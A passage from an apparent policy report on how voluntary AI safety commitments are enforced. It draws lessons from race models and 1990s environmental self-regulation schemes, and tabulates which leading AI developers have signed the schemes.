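In the United States, the most obvious candidate to enforce these commitments is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency. A law firm's note, *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023), pointed out that the FTC can act against companies that break public promises to consumers. The FTC has brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two former schemes for transferring Europeans' data to America. Most states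 have similar powers. The FTC considers the overall impression a statement gives an ordinary consumer, so vague wording is not a complete defence.

The note conceded that the companies had agreed only to what they wanted to agree to, and that most of the FTC's privacy cases end in settlements. Bender and Brandie Nonnecke, a technology policy researcher, both told Tech Brew that the FTC was an effective regulator, but neither expected much from the commitments. A company can also easily avoid a rule against deception by announcing that it is dropping a promise before acting against it, which makes it much harder to accuse the company of misleading anyone. California's SB 53 goes further by requiring the largest developers to have a framework and follow it.

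Rival companies would often be the first to suspect a broken promise, but they can do little to punish it beyond publicising it or ceasing to share safety information. They cannot slow a competitor down as players do in the Han model, and a joint effort to do so could break antitrust law. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes giving insurers the task of enforcement. If the law required frontier developers to carry insurance and encouraged them to insure each other, their shared insurer could set common safety rules with the government's approval, although membership would no longer be voluntary.

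Companies that break voluntary commitments can also face less formal penalties. A reader with experience of such commitments in other industries objected to the Center for AI Safety's claim that companies could break them without serious repercussions. The reader wrote that a company that does so looks untrustworthy to regulators and its own employees, and that if it is publicly traded, shareholders may claim it misled them. Large organisations also find it hard to dismantle teams and procedures once they exist. This last point is a good answer to the charge that signing is only symbolic, because a company that signs for the publicity may still hire people to keep the promise, but it applies only where the promise was specific enough to need a team. Officials can also threaten regulation, though this works only while companies believe them.

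### Where the models fit AI badly

Barrett's pessimism is mainly about large groups, and frontier AI has few developers. An agreement among three countries is a failure in his ten-country example, but it would include everyone if there were only three countries. Members of a small group can also watch each other more closely. However, *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) notes that even with few laboratories, it still takes effort to negotiate each deal and check that the other side keeps it.

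The same companies also compete repeatedly, releasing new models every few months, whereas the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their safety levels once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than the firms can at top speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

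If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, it is no longer in a firm's interest to race regardless of what happens, and the firms can hold back to the pace of safety research without outside enforcement. At risk levels in between, either outcome can last. Each firm does what it expects the other to do, although both would earn more by holding back. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, because waiting for it slows a firm less.

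A public promise could be useful in the middle case even if nobody enforces it, because each firm needs a reason to expect restraint from the other, and the promise might provide one. But this depends on firms seeing what their rivals do. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that develop models internally before releasing them. The longer a firm can hide its progress, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival reacts. At intermediate levels of risk, a long enough delay makes restraint impossible to sustain.

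Openness about capabilities therefore helps in Fudenberg and Koh's model, while it raised the danger in the 2013 model, because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they learn. The threat of an all-out race after any breach keeps them cooperating, but the FAO explained why such threats may not be believable. After a breach, everyone would gain by forgiving it and cooperating again, and a company that expects forgiveness has less to fear from cheating.

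All these models treat safety mainly as a cost, or as protection against a shared disaster, but some safety work also brings in customers. A bank choosing an AI model wants one that does not leak data or follow a stranger's instructions, and a developer may test for those faults whether or not it has promised to. Companies also share an interest in avoiding what *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* calls an "AI Three Mile Island", after the 1979 nuclear accident, because one company's disaster could turn the public against all of them.

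Commercial pressure is stronger in some industries than in others. Han and colleagues compare AI with vaccines, which a company must show regulators are safe before it can sell them. Most AI developers can release a model and start earning revenue without first showing that it is safe. Customers will notice if the model is unreliable, but they can't easily tell whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, so a company that doesn't test for this is unlikely to lose sales.

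## The case that government pressure decides who joins

Governments can put pressure on developers where customers do not. Companies may join a voluntary scheme when staying out could bring a stricter law, lost contracts or official displeasure, and lose interest once that risk fades. If so, they will accept even an expensive scheme as long as the likely alternative is worse.

Sometimes both sides state the bargain openly. In 1995, for example, Germany's major industry associations agreed to cut carbon dioxide emissions to 20 per cent below 1990 levels by 2005, and the government signalled that it would hold off on an energy tax (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2009, *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*). More often the threat is vague, and companies have to guess how serious it is.

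### Bargaining under the threat of a law

Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled a regulator and a polluting firm that negotiate over how much the firm will cut its pollution. If they don't agree, the legislature may pass a law forcing the firm to act. The firm compares the cost of a voluntary deal with the cost of the law multiplied by the chance that it passes.

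Suppose the law would cost the firm $50 million and has a 30 per cent chance of passing. A risk-neutral firm, which cares only about average costs, will accept a voluntary scheme that costs up to $15 million. If the chance drops to 5 per cent, the limit falls to $2.5 million. A firm that joined a $10 million scheme under the stronger threat would then be better off leaving.

The regulator also has a limit, because it can wait for the law. Suppose the law would cut the firm's pollution by 100 tonnes, at $500,000 a tonne, and the regulator cares only about the number of tonnes. With a 30 per cent chance of a law, waiting would cut 30 tonnes on average, so the regulator should refuse any deal that cuts less. The firm's expected cost from waiting is $15 million. Under a voluntary deal it can choose its own methods, and if this lowers its cost to $400,000 a tonne, the same $15 million pays for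 37.5 tonnes. The two sides can therefore settle anywhere between 30 and 37.5 tonnes. With a 5 per cent chance of a law, they can settle only between 5 and 6.25 tonnes.

An agreement is therefore possible under almost any threat, but the firm agrees to smaller cuts when the threat is weak. Even in the better case, it makes little more than a third of the cuts that the law would require. The outcome within the range depends on which side has more bargaining power.

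When the threat of regulation is weak, this explanation and the sceptics' both predict that many companies will sign undemanding promises, so only cases where the threat is strong can distinguish them. Even then, a company may lobby against the bill instead of signing if lobbying costs less than the voluntary scheme.

### When the law would affect every firm

A law usually applies to a whole industry, and each firm would rather have the others prevent it. Suppose ten firms each face the $50 million law, again with a 30 per cent chance of passing, and each firm that joins a voluntary scheme lowers that chance by three percentage points. A firm that joins saves an average of $1.5 million for itself and $15 million for the whole industry. If membership costs each firm $5 million, all ten would gain if everyone joined, but none has a reason to join on its own.

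Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, studied a case in which free-riding does less damage. In their model, an industry must meet a shared emissions target or pay an emissions tax, and some firms have an incentive to join even though others free-ride. Suppose six firms out of ten can just meet the target. If one of the six leaves, every firm is taxed, including the one that left, so all six stay and the other four pay nothing.

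This works because each of the six knows that its own effort matters. When the threat is vaguer and nobody can say how many signatures would satisfy a legislature, a firm can't tell whether its own would make a difference.

A government can also avoid the free-rider problem by pressuring firms individually. A company that loses a contract because it stayed out of a scheme bears that loss alone, whatever its rivals do. For AI developers that want federal contracts, this pressure may matter more than a bill in Congress.

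### Three schemes from the 1990s

Voluntary American pollution schemes provide a better test of these ideas than AI does, because many similar firms stayed out and researchers could see what both participants and non-participants emitted. Since 1987, larger manufacturing plants have had to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals to the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register run by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), whether or not they have promised any cuts. For power companies, researchers could use federal data on carbon dioxide emissions and electricity output.

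In 1991 the EPA began the 33/50 programme, asking companies to help cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals to 33 per cent below 1988 levels by 1992 and 50 per cent below by 1995. According to *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011), the agency wrote to the 600 largest emitters in March 1991, to 5,000 more companies that summer and to another 2,500 over the next three years. About 1,300 joined, only 16 per cent of the companies invited, but they accounted for more than 60 per cent of the 1988 emissions. Members received certificates and favourable publicity. They did not have to set a numerical target, and the EPA did not penalise companies that refused or dropped out.

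The chemical industry's reputation collapsed during the 1980s, most of all after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care, the industry's own scheme, and required its members to take part. Jennifer Nash, who studied similar codes, found that they arise in industries that citizens and government distrust or consider inherently unsafe.

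The scheme contained more than 100 management practices, but each company decided how much to reduce its pollution. Chief executives signed an annual self-assessment, which no outsider had to check. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a board member of the association called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

Climate Challenge fits the bargaining model most closely. Electric utilities and the US Department of Energy set it up in the mid-1990s, when the Clinton administration was considering tradable permits for greenhouse gas emissions. The department wrote on its website that "an effective voluntary effort may negate the need for legislation or regulation". Each utility chose its own commitment for 2000 and could leave at any time without penalty.

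### Who joined

Delmas and Montes-Sancho compared 132 large investor-owned utilities. Of these, 62 signed up to Climate Challenge at its launch ceremony in March 1995, 21 joined later and 49 never joined.

Utilities were more likely to join at the launch if they spent more on cases before regulators, or if their state's members of Congress voted for environmental measures. Neither factor distinguished the late joiners from the utilities that stayed out. Delmas and Montes-Sancho found no detectable effect from public support for environmental causes, which they measured by state membership of the Sierra Club, a campaign group. This is good evidence that pressure from politicians and regulators affected who joined early, although pressure was not the only influence. Early joiners were also more likely to belong to the trade association and to be among the largest sellers in their state.

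But one measure of government pressure, the share of a state's employees who worked on the environment, had no significant effect on who joined. Delmas and Montes-Sancho suggest that many of these employees may have looked after parks and had little to do with power companies.

The motives of firms in 33/50 were more mixed. Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, found that chemical companies had strong incentives to join to avoid legal liabilities and the cost of future regulation. Public recognition also mattered. Innes and Sam (2008) found that companies joined in the hope of lighter enforcement, to head off regulation and to avoid boycotts, but found no sign that they joined to attract environmentally minded customers. The EPA had promised that participation would be "enforcement neutral", so companies that expected lenient treatment evidently did not believe the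 promise.

Campaigners can create pressure too. Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation* describes an advertisement that named major polluters. Companies that featured prominently in it immediately went to the EPA and promised to do better. Late in 1995, the Council on Economic Priorities, a non-profit, put Virginia Power on a list of the country's worst polluters, partly because the company had not joined Climate Challenge. Fear of the government is hard to separate from fear of bad publicity in cases like these, since bad publicity can also lead to regulation.

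The companies with the most to lose from the chemical industry's poor reputation were the most likely to join Responsible Care. King and Lenox found that members tended to be larger, better known and more focused on chemicals than other firms. A company the size of DuPont might gain enough from an improvement in the industry's image to join even if smaller rivals benefited without joining.

Members of Responsible Care also polluted more than other companies of similar size in the same industry. But utilities that joined Climate Challenge early had invested more in air pollution controls than those that stayed out, while late joiners had invested less. Dirtier firms may join because they need the protection, and cleaner firms to get credit for what they have already done. The Department of Energy had suggested that early cuts in emissions might count towards future legal requirements.

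Because of these differences, simply comparing members with non-members is misleading. A useless scheme will look effective if cleaner firms join it, and a useful scheme may look harmful if firms join because they find it hard to reduce pollution. Researchers therefore have to separate selection, meaning which firms join, from the effect of joining.

There is much less evidence on whether firms leave when pressure fades. Responsible Care grew from 130 companies in 1990 to 160 in 1996, and King and Lenox saw no sign that cleaner companies were leaving. An early draft of Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* estimated that, for an otherwise average plant, the chance that its owner belonged to Responsible Care was 91 per cent if the owner had been a member the year before and under 2 per cent if it had not.

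A company could not leave Responsible Care without also giving up its trade association's lobbying and other services, which may explain why so few left. Leaving also attracts attention, whereas a member that no longer fears regulation can stop making an effort without changing the list of signatories.

### Whether joining reduced pollution

Releases of the 17 chemicals in 33/50 fell by 47 per cent during the programme, and the EPA said it had reached the 50 per cent goal in 1994, a year early. But the goal used 1988 as its baseline, three years before the first invitations, so cuts that companies made before anyone joined also counted towards it.

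Companies that stayed out cut their emissions as well. Vidovic and Khanna reported the following reductions between 1991 and 1995.

| Group | Joined | Did not join |
|---|---|---|
| 368 publicly owned firms | 42.4% | 43.6% |
| All 7,430 firms in the EPA's data | 41.8% | 30.4% |
| 2,034 facilities of publicly owned firms that had joined | 46.3% | 42.8% |
| All 6,811 facilities of firms that had joined | 52.3% | 39.5% |

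Depending on the sample, companies that joined did much better, slightly better or slightly worse than those that didn't. None of these comparisons adjusts for differences between the groups.

Khanna and Damon did adjust for them, and found that joining led to a statistically significant fall in chemical companies' releases between 1991 and 1993. Joining also reduced the companies' current return on investment, though it raised their expected long-run profits. This is evidence that joining cost companies something, but the study covers only one industry and the programme's first years.

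Vidovic and Khanna studied the 2,034 facilities in the table and reached a different conclusion. After allowing for each facility's past emissions and its likelihood of taking part, they found no significant link between a facility's own commitment and its later emissions. The parent companies had all joined, but only 126 of the facilities had made a commitment of their own. The EPA gave the publicity to the parent company, so the study tested commitments that brought a facility little reward.

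The result is weaker evidence about the programme as a whole, because a facility that had made no commitment might still have cut its emissions to help its parent company keep a promise. In this comparison, such cuts would hide an effect of the programme. Bi and Khanna, in *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program* (2012), found that participants cut releases faster than non-participants, though the effect was weaker when they used data on firms' participation. Vidovic and Khanna objected to an earlier version of that study because it did not separate uncommitted facilities whose parents had joined from those whose parents had not. On balance, 33/50 may have sped up some reductions, but many would have happened without it.

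The results for Responsible Care are worse. King and Lenox followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of production. Members improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but that test depended on the few companies that joined or left during the period.

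*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. To separate the effect of joining Responsible Care from existing differences between firms that joined and firms that didn't, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for influences on a company's decision to join that should not directly affect pollution at a given plant. For example, local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might lead Dow to join, but would not by itself make Dow clean up a plant in Louisiana. They also used companies' membership of the trade association before Responsible Care existed.

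Membership of the scheme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside it. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase cancelled out roughly four years of progress.

The size of that increase is uncertain. The main estimate in the earlier draft, which covered 2,735 plants and measured pollution per employee, was a small increase that was not statistically significant, with a plausible range from a 2 per cent fall to a 12 per cent rise. The method also assumes that finding a cleaner process for one plant does not make it much cheaper for a company to clean up its others. But neither version is evidence that membership reduced pollution by much.

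The draft also shows how misleading a comparison can be if it ignores which kinds of company join. Members' plants appeared to pollute about 20 per cent more per employee before Gamper-Rabindran and Finger corrected for this, but only 3 to 5 per cent more afterwards, so most of the apparent harm came from the kind of company that joined.

A promise to reduce pollution could increase it. King and Lenox suggest that membership can act as a "smoke screen" because it makes good and bad companies look alike. A member can point to the scheme after an accident or when campaigners complain, so it has less reason to spend money on real improvements. This only works while outsiders can't easily judge what each member is doing.

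Climate Challenge had no significant effect overall on carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity. Early joiners cut theirs by 14.1 per cent relative to non-participants, but late joiners did no better than non-participants. Delmas and Montes-Sancho argue that regulators and campaigners watched the early joiners more closely. By October 1996 the Department of Energy was also announcing that members had pledged almost half of the cuts the United States had promised internationally, so a utility that joined later could assume the programme would look successful without its help.

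The early joiners might have made the same emissions cuts without signing, because they faced more political pressure and had already invested more in pollution controls. Delmas and Montes-Sancho tried to correct for this by first predicting which utilities would join early or late, but no such correction can account for every way the early joiners differed. There were also only 21 late joiners, a small group to draw conclusions from.

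The bargaining model suggests that a threat of regulation can lead non-members to cut pollution too, since the law would also apply to them. Any study that compares members with non-members would then find little difference, even if the threat had changed the whole industry. Something like this may have happened in the chemical industry. After Responsible Care began, non-members improved faster than before, while members kept improving at much the same rate. King and Lenox suggest that the scheme may have drawn attention to the companies outside it.

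### What outside certification could add

All these results for Responsible Care come from before the scheme introduced independent certification that members followed the codes. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) pointed out that earlier research had covered the scheme only up to 2001. Its poor record in the 1990s therefore suggests that self-assessment was inadequate, but does not show how much certification would have helped.

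King and Lenox compare the scheme with one that seems to have worked better, run by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body for American nuclear plants. Twice, the institute passed its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The commission could carry out its own inspection, and in one case it ordered a shutdown, so a company that ignored the institute risked serious trouble with a regulator. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", who know what each company is doing and have no stake in the result.

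The comparison cannot separate the value of outside inspection from that of penalties, because the nuclear industry had both. The nuclear industry also had fewer companies than the chemical industry, and regulation limited competition between them.

Certification is also only as useful as the standard behind it. Responsible Care's codes required companies to have certain programmes and staff, but not to meet any emissions level. An auditor could confirm that a company had a waste-reduction programme even if its pollution was rising. Signatories of the 2026 White House accord have agreed to hire auditors, and the same problem could arise if those auditors check only whether a developer has a testing procedure.

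### What does not carry over to AI

Researchers could test the pollution schemes because the law made both members and non-members report the same information. They could count pounds of each chemical, weight them by toxicity and compare plants of similar size. AI safety effort has no such common measure. One developer may report how many hours outside experts spent on red-teaming, and another how often its model refused dangerous requests, but there is no way to convert one figure into the other.

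Companies' voluntary reports are a poor substitute for mandatory data. Vidovic and Khanna cite research by Kim and Lyon, who found that American companies' voluntary reports of greenhouse gas reductions were biased in the companies' favour. The mandatory pollution data also had weaknesses, because companies reported their own figures. King and Lenox warned that members of Responsible Care might have looked dirtier than other companies partly because they reported more carefully. Similarly, an AI developer that searches thoroughly for dangerous abilities and publishes what it finds could look worse than one that does neither.

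Making chemicals or electricity also routinely produces emissions, so there is new data every year. The worst harms that AI developers promise to guard against would be rare. King and Lenox left accidents out of their measure of performance because a company can be careless for years without having one. Outsiders likewise learn very little from a year without a disaster about how carefully an AI company tests its models.

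The effect of signing is also hard to measure because only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, whereas Gamper-Rabindran and Finger could compare thousands of plants. If all the developers sign, there is no similar company to compare them with. If one refuses, it may differ from the others in too many ways to show what signing achieved.

The selection problem applies here too, and a company that signs under pressure may respond to that pressure in other ways. But signatures are public and dated, so it is easier to study when AI companies join a scheme than whether joining makes their models safer.

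## How many developers have signed, and which have not

Most schemes publish the names of their signatories, and the totals have mostly grown. The 2023 White House commitments went from seven companies to 16 in a year, and Canada's code went from 22 organisations to 46 in less than a year. But many of the newcomers are banks, consultancies and software companies that use AI more than they develop it. At least 11 of the 12 developers of leading models counted below have signed a general safety pledge, yet no single scheme includes more than nine of them.

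### Ten schemes and their signatories

| Scheme | Date | What companies promised | Early count | Latest count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July 2023 | Testing, security, research and labelling of AI content | 7 | 16 (July 2024) |
| Canada's generative AI code | September 2023 | Risk management, testing and disclosure | 22 (May 2024) | 46 (June 2026) |
| Munich elections accord | February 2024 | Action against deceptive AI content in elections | 20 | 27 (2024) |
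| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | May 2024 | A published safety framework | 16 | 20 (February 2025) |
| CAISI testing agreements | August 2024 | Government access to models for testing | 2 | 5 (May 2026) |
| EU AI Pact | September 2024 | Early preparation for the AI Act | Over 100 | Over 200 (2025) |
| Chinese AI Industry Alliance commitments | December 2024 | Safety teams, red-teaming, data security and transparency | 17 | At least 17 |
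| OECD reporting framework for the G7 code | February 2025 | Public answers to a common set of questions | 19 (April 2025) | 44 (November 2026) |
| EU code of practice | July 2025 | Set ways of meeting the AI Act's duties | 26 | 21, plus xAI for one chapter (September 2026) |
| White House accord | September 2026 | Internal controls, internal checks, outside audits and board oversight | 6 | 6 (December 2026) |

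A large number of signatories can be a poor guide to participation by AI developers, as Canada's voluntary code illustrates. The Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne launches voluntary code of conduct* (2023) announced the code with immediate effect, and the law firm Deeth Williams Wall described it as guidance for the period before AI-specific regulation came into force. Parliament's AI bill lapsed in January 2025, but the code stayed in place. In March 2025, six more organisations joined the existing 40, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada moves toward safe and responsible artificial intelligence* (2025). The total was still 46 in June 2026.

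The signatories of Canada's voluntary code include Mastercard, the bank CIBC, a charity for blind people and the body that regulates Quebec's real-estate brokers. Cohere, a Toronto company that builds language models, is one of the few developers among them. Of the code's 18 measures, 16 apply to developers of publicly available systems, including red-teaming and third-party audits before release, while only six apply to organisations that manage such systems (Government of Canada, 2023). A bank that only manages a system and a company that develops one each count as one signatory, although the developer has promised far more.

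When the OECD opened its framework for reporting on the G7 Hiroshima AI code, 13 companies had committed to take part, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* announced the first batch of reports, which came from 19 organisations. By the end of 2025 there were 25 reports. In June 2026 the OECD launched a second version of the framework, designed to bring in a wider range of organisations, including those that only deploy AI (OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*).

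Organizations submitted another 35 reports by the end of November 2026. Nineteen came from newcomers, such as the Paris transport operator RATP and the advertising company Criteo. Cohere was the only newcomer well known for developing large language models. A Korean preparatory school has now submitted two reports.

The OECD dates every report in its register, so readers can check which organisations have filed again. Nine of the 25 that reported in 2025, including Amazon and SoftBank, had not done so by the end of November 2026. Some may be late, since the OECD invites updates every year and a few of the nine first reported in autumn 2025. The total, which rose from 25 organisations to 44, does not show these missing updates.

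The EU AI Pact is the largest scheme but the least informative about frontier safety. The European Commission started it so that companies would prepare for the AI Act before its deadlines. Its three core pledges are to draw up a strategy for governing the company's use of AI, to identify systems that the Act might class as high-risk, and to teach staff about AI. None of them involves testing a model for dangerous abilities. The pledges suit businesses such as airlines and telephone companies, and many of the signatories are companies of that kind.

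At the other extreme, the September 2026 accord has only six signatories and is aimed at companies that train and deploy frontier models. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, listed its four layers: controls on a model's abilities and behaviour, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors. Stan reported that the six companies were still the only signatories in December, when they accepted their first deadlines.

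### Coverage of twelve leading developers

The table uses the same twelve developers for every scheme, which makes the schemes easier to compare. Seven are American (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon), four are Chinese (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu) and one is French (Mistral). The last column covers only OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI.

| Scheme | Which of the twelve joined | Coverage of the twelve | Coverage of the five |
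|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon | 50% | 80% |
| Canada's code | None | 0% | 0% |
| Munich accord | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon | 50% | 80% |
| Seoul commitments | All except Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot | 75% | 100% |
| CAISI agreements, May 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, xAI | 42% | 80% |
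| EU AI Pact, at launch | OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon | 33% | 40% |
| Chinese alliance's commitments | Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu at least | At least 25% | 0% |
| OECD reports, either year | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon | 42% | 60% |
| EU code, all chapters | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral | 50% | 60% |
| EU code, safety chapter | The same six and xAI | 58% | 80% |
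| White House accord, 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI | 42% | 100% |

A few entries depend on judgement. The social network X signed the Munich accord, but xAI was a separate company then and bought X only in 2025. Counting X's signature as xAI's would raise the share of the twelve developers that signed to 58 per cent. The OECD row counts any company that has reported at least once, so it includes Amazon.

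The Seoul commitments have by far the widest coverage of these schemes, and are the only ones to include a Chinese developer alongside American and European ones. The UK government announced that the signatories came from the United States, China and the Middle East, among other places, and had agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not reduce extreme risks sufficiently. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* contrasted the signatories with the eight companies that had backed government access to models at Bletchley Park six months earlier, which it called Western-centric. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reports that more organisations were added later, bringing the total to 20.

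Coverage under the two White House schemes, by contrast, fell from six of the twelve developers in the 2023 commitments to five in the 2026 accord, because xAI joined while Microsoft and Amazon stayed out. On the list of five, however, coverage rose from 80 per cent to 100 per cent. It is therefore true both that all five of those American developers have signed the accord and that most of the world's leading developers have not.

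Both lists can be defended. Microsoft and Amazon build their own models but also earn a great deal from selling access to other companies' models, so leaving them off a list of companies at the very front is reasonable, though less so if the choice is made after seeing that they declined to sign. The list of five matches the accord's signatories exactly, apart from Nvidia, so anyone who chose it for that reason would be certain to find full participation.

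Press reports often don't state which companies they count as major developers. In June 2026, *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) described Meta as the only major American developer that had not agreed to federal review. But Amazon was not among the five companies with agreements announced by May. Unless Amazon had made an agreement since then, the description is correct only if Amazon is not a major developer.

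Of the ten schemes in the table, OpenAI and Google have each joined eight, Anthropic and Microsoft seven, and Amazon six. Meta and xAI have each joined four, if xAI's partial signature of the EU code counts. Mistral and Zhipu have each joined two. A new scheme therefore mostly adds to the promises of developers that had already made several.

### The EU code of practice

Unlike the other schemes, the EU code covers legal duties that companies have whether or not they sign. The AI Act binds any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, and the code sets out one way to meet those duties. By its own terms, the code does not create new obligations or extend existing ones, as the law firm Paul, Weiss noted.

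The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has three chapters. The transparency chapter contains a standard form for documenting a model, and the copyright chapter helps a company adopt the copyright policy that the EU AI Act requires. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk if training a model took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. A small company can therefore sign all three chapters without having to do anything yet under the third.

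The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than they would have if they proved compliance in other ways. Signatories also sit on a taskforce, chaired by the Commission's AI Office, that discusses how to apply the code. The EU's AI Act requires the Commission to consider a company's commitments under a code when it sets a fine. Fines for developers of general-purpose models can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with Meta's 2024 revenue, the maximum would be close to $5 billion.

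In return, a signatory gives up some freedom to argue about what the Act requires. The Act requires developers of the riskiest models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, but it leaves most of the details open, and the code fills in many of them. For example, under the code a developer should generally bring in independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. A company that thinks the Act requires less than the code does has a reason not to sign.

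Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025, about a week after it came out. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and contained measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". The Commission says the code only helps companies meet duties they already have. The two positions do not quite contradict each other, because a detailed but optional method of compliance can go further than a loosely worded law requires.

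xAI signed only the safety chapter. It said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation", and it called the copyright provisions overreach. As the European Commission points out, xAI still has to show by other means that it complies with the Act's rules on copyright and transparency.

Google had similar complaints but signed the whole code. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, warned that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe, and objected to possible departures from existing copyright law and to requirements that might expose trade secrets. Dislike of the code therefore cannot by itself explain Meta's refusal. Google may have valued legal certainty more, or Meta may have been more willing to have a dispute with Brussels, but it is not clear which from their public statements.

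The Commission's list of 1 August 2025 had some 26 companies, according to Kroet (2025). By September 2026 it had 21 full signatories, with xAI listed separately. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI were on both lists, so the companies that dropped off were less prominent. The list gives no reason for the change. Some of those companies may never have developed general-purpose models, which would make the shorter list more accurate. Meta and all four Chinese developers were still missing.

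Euronews reported in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) that the Act's rules on AI models became enforceable in August 2026. The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, although both had signed the full code. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response.

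That November, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to enforce both the Act and the code fully. They argued that the most demanding obligations depend on what developers declare about themselves, and that the EU must be able to check those declarations, for instance on computing power and test results. If the Commission cannot check them, it may struggle to distinguish signatories from companies that refused to sign.

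### Chinese developers

Chinese companies are the most consistently absent. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot have joined none of the Western or international schemes in the table, and Zhipu has joined only the Seoul commitments. Without these four, coverage of the remaining eight companies on the list would rise from 75 to 100 per cent for the Seoul commitments and from 58 to 88 per cent for the EU safety chapter.

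The absence of Chinese developers from the White House commitments and CAISI's agreements is not much evidence about their attitude to safety, though their absence from other schemes means more. The White House chose which companies to approach in 2023 and 2026, and neither set of promises was designed with Chinese developers in mind. CAISI's agreements give an American agency with a national security role access to unreleased models. A Chinese company could hardly accept such an agreement, and Washington might not offer one.

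The EU code is a better test because any provider of a general-purpose model can join by emailing a form to the Commission. The OECD's framework is open to organisations anywhere, and companies from Japan, Korea, India and Israel have used it. The four Chinese developers could have joined either scheme, but none has. They may see little benefit in signing, since a European customer who downloads a model and runs it locally might not care whether its developer signed. They may also prefer not to give detailed documents to a foreign regulator. These explanations are guesses, because none of the four has publicly refused as Meta did.

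In December 2024 the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a Chinese body with close links to the government, published its own safety commitments with 17 initial signatories, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. They promised to set up teams responsible for safety, red-team their models, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about what their models can do. Much of this resembles what American companies had promised the White House the year before.

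If the Chinese scheme is counted alongside Seoul's, the number of developers with at least one general safety pledge rises from nine to eleven of the twelve, or 92 per cent. This is the most favourable way to measure breadth, but it combines schemes with different texts and hosts. Seoul's central promise, to publish a safety framework, is also more specific than a promise to carry out red-teaming. Someone worried that competition will push developers to cut corners would want rivals to be bound by the same promise, and only Zhipu, of the twelve, has signed both schemes.

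### Developers that publish their models' weights

Mistral and the four Chinese companies have built their reputations largely on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Two of these five signed at Seoul, compared with all seven other companies. None of the five has signed either White House scheme or made an agreement with CAISI.

Four of the five open-weight developers are Chinese, so nationality explains their apparent reluctance to sign safety commitments at least as well as openness does. Mistral, the only one that isn't Chinese, joined both the Seoul commitments and the full EU code. Meta signed the 2023 White House commitments, the Munich accord and the Seoul commitments during the years when it released its Llama models openly. Two companies are too few to prove anything, but neither case supports the idea that publishing weights stops a company from signing.

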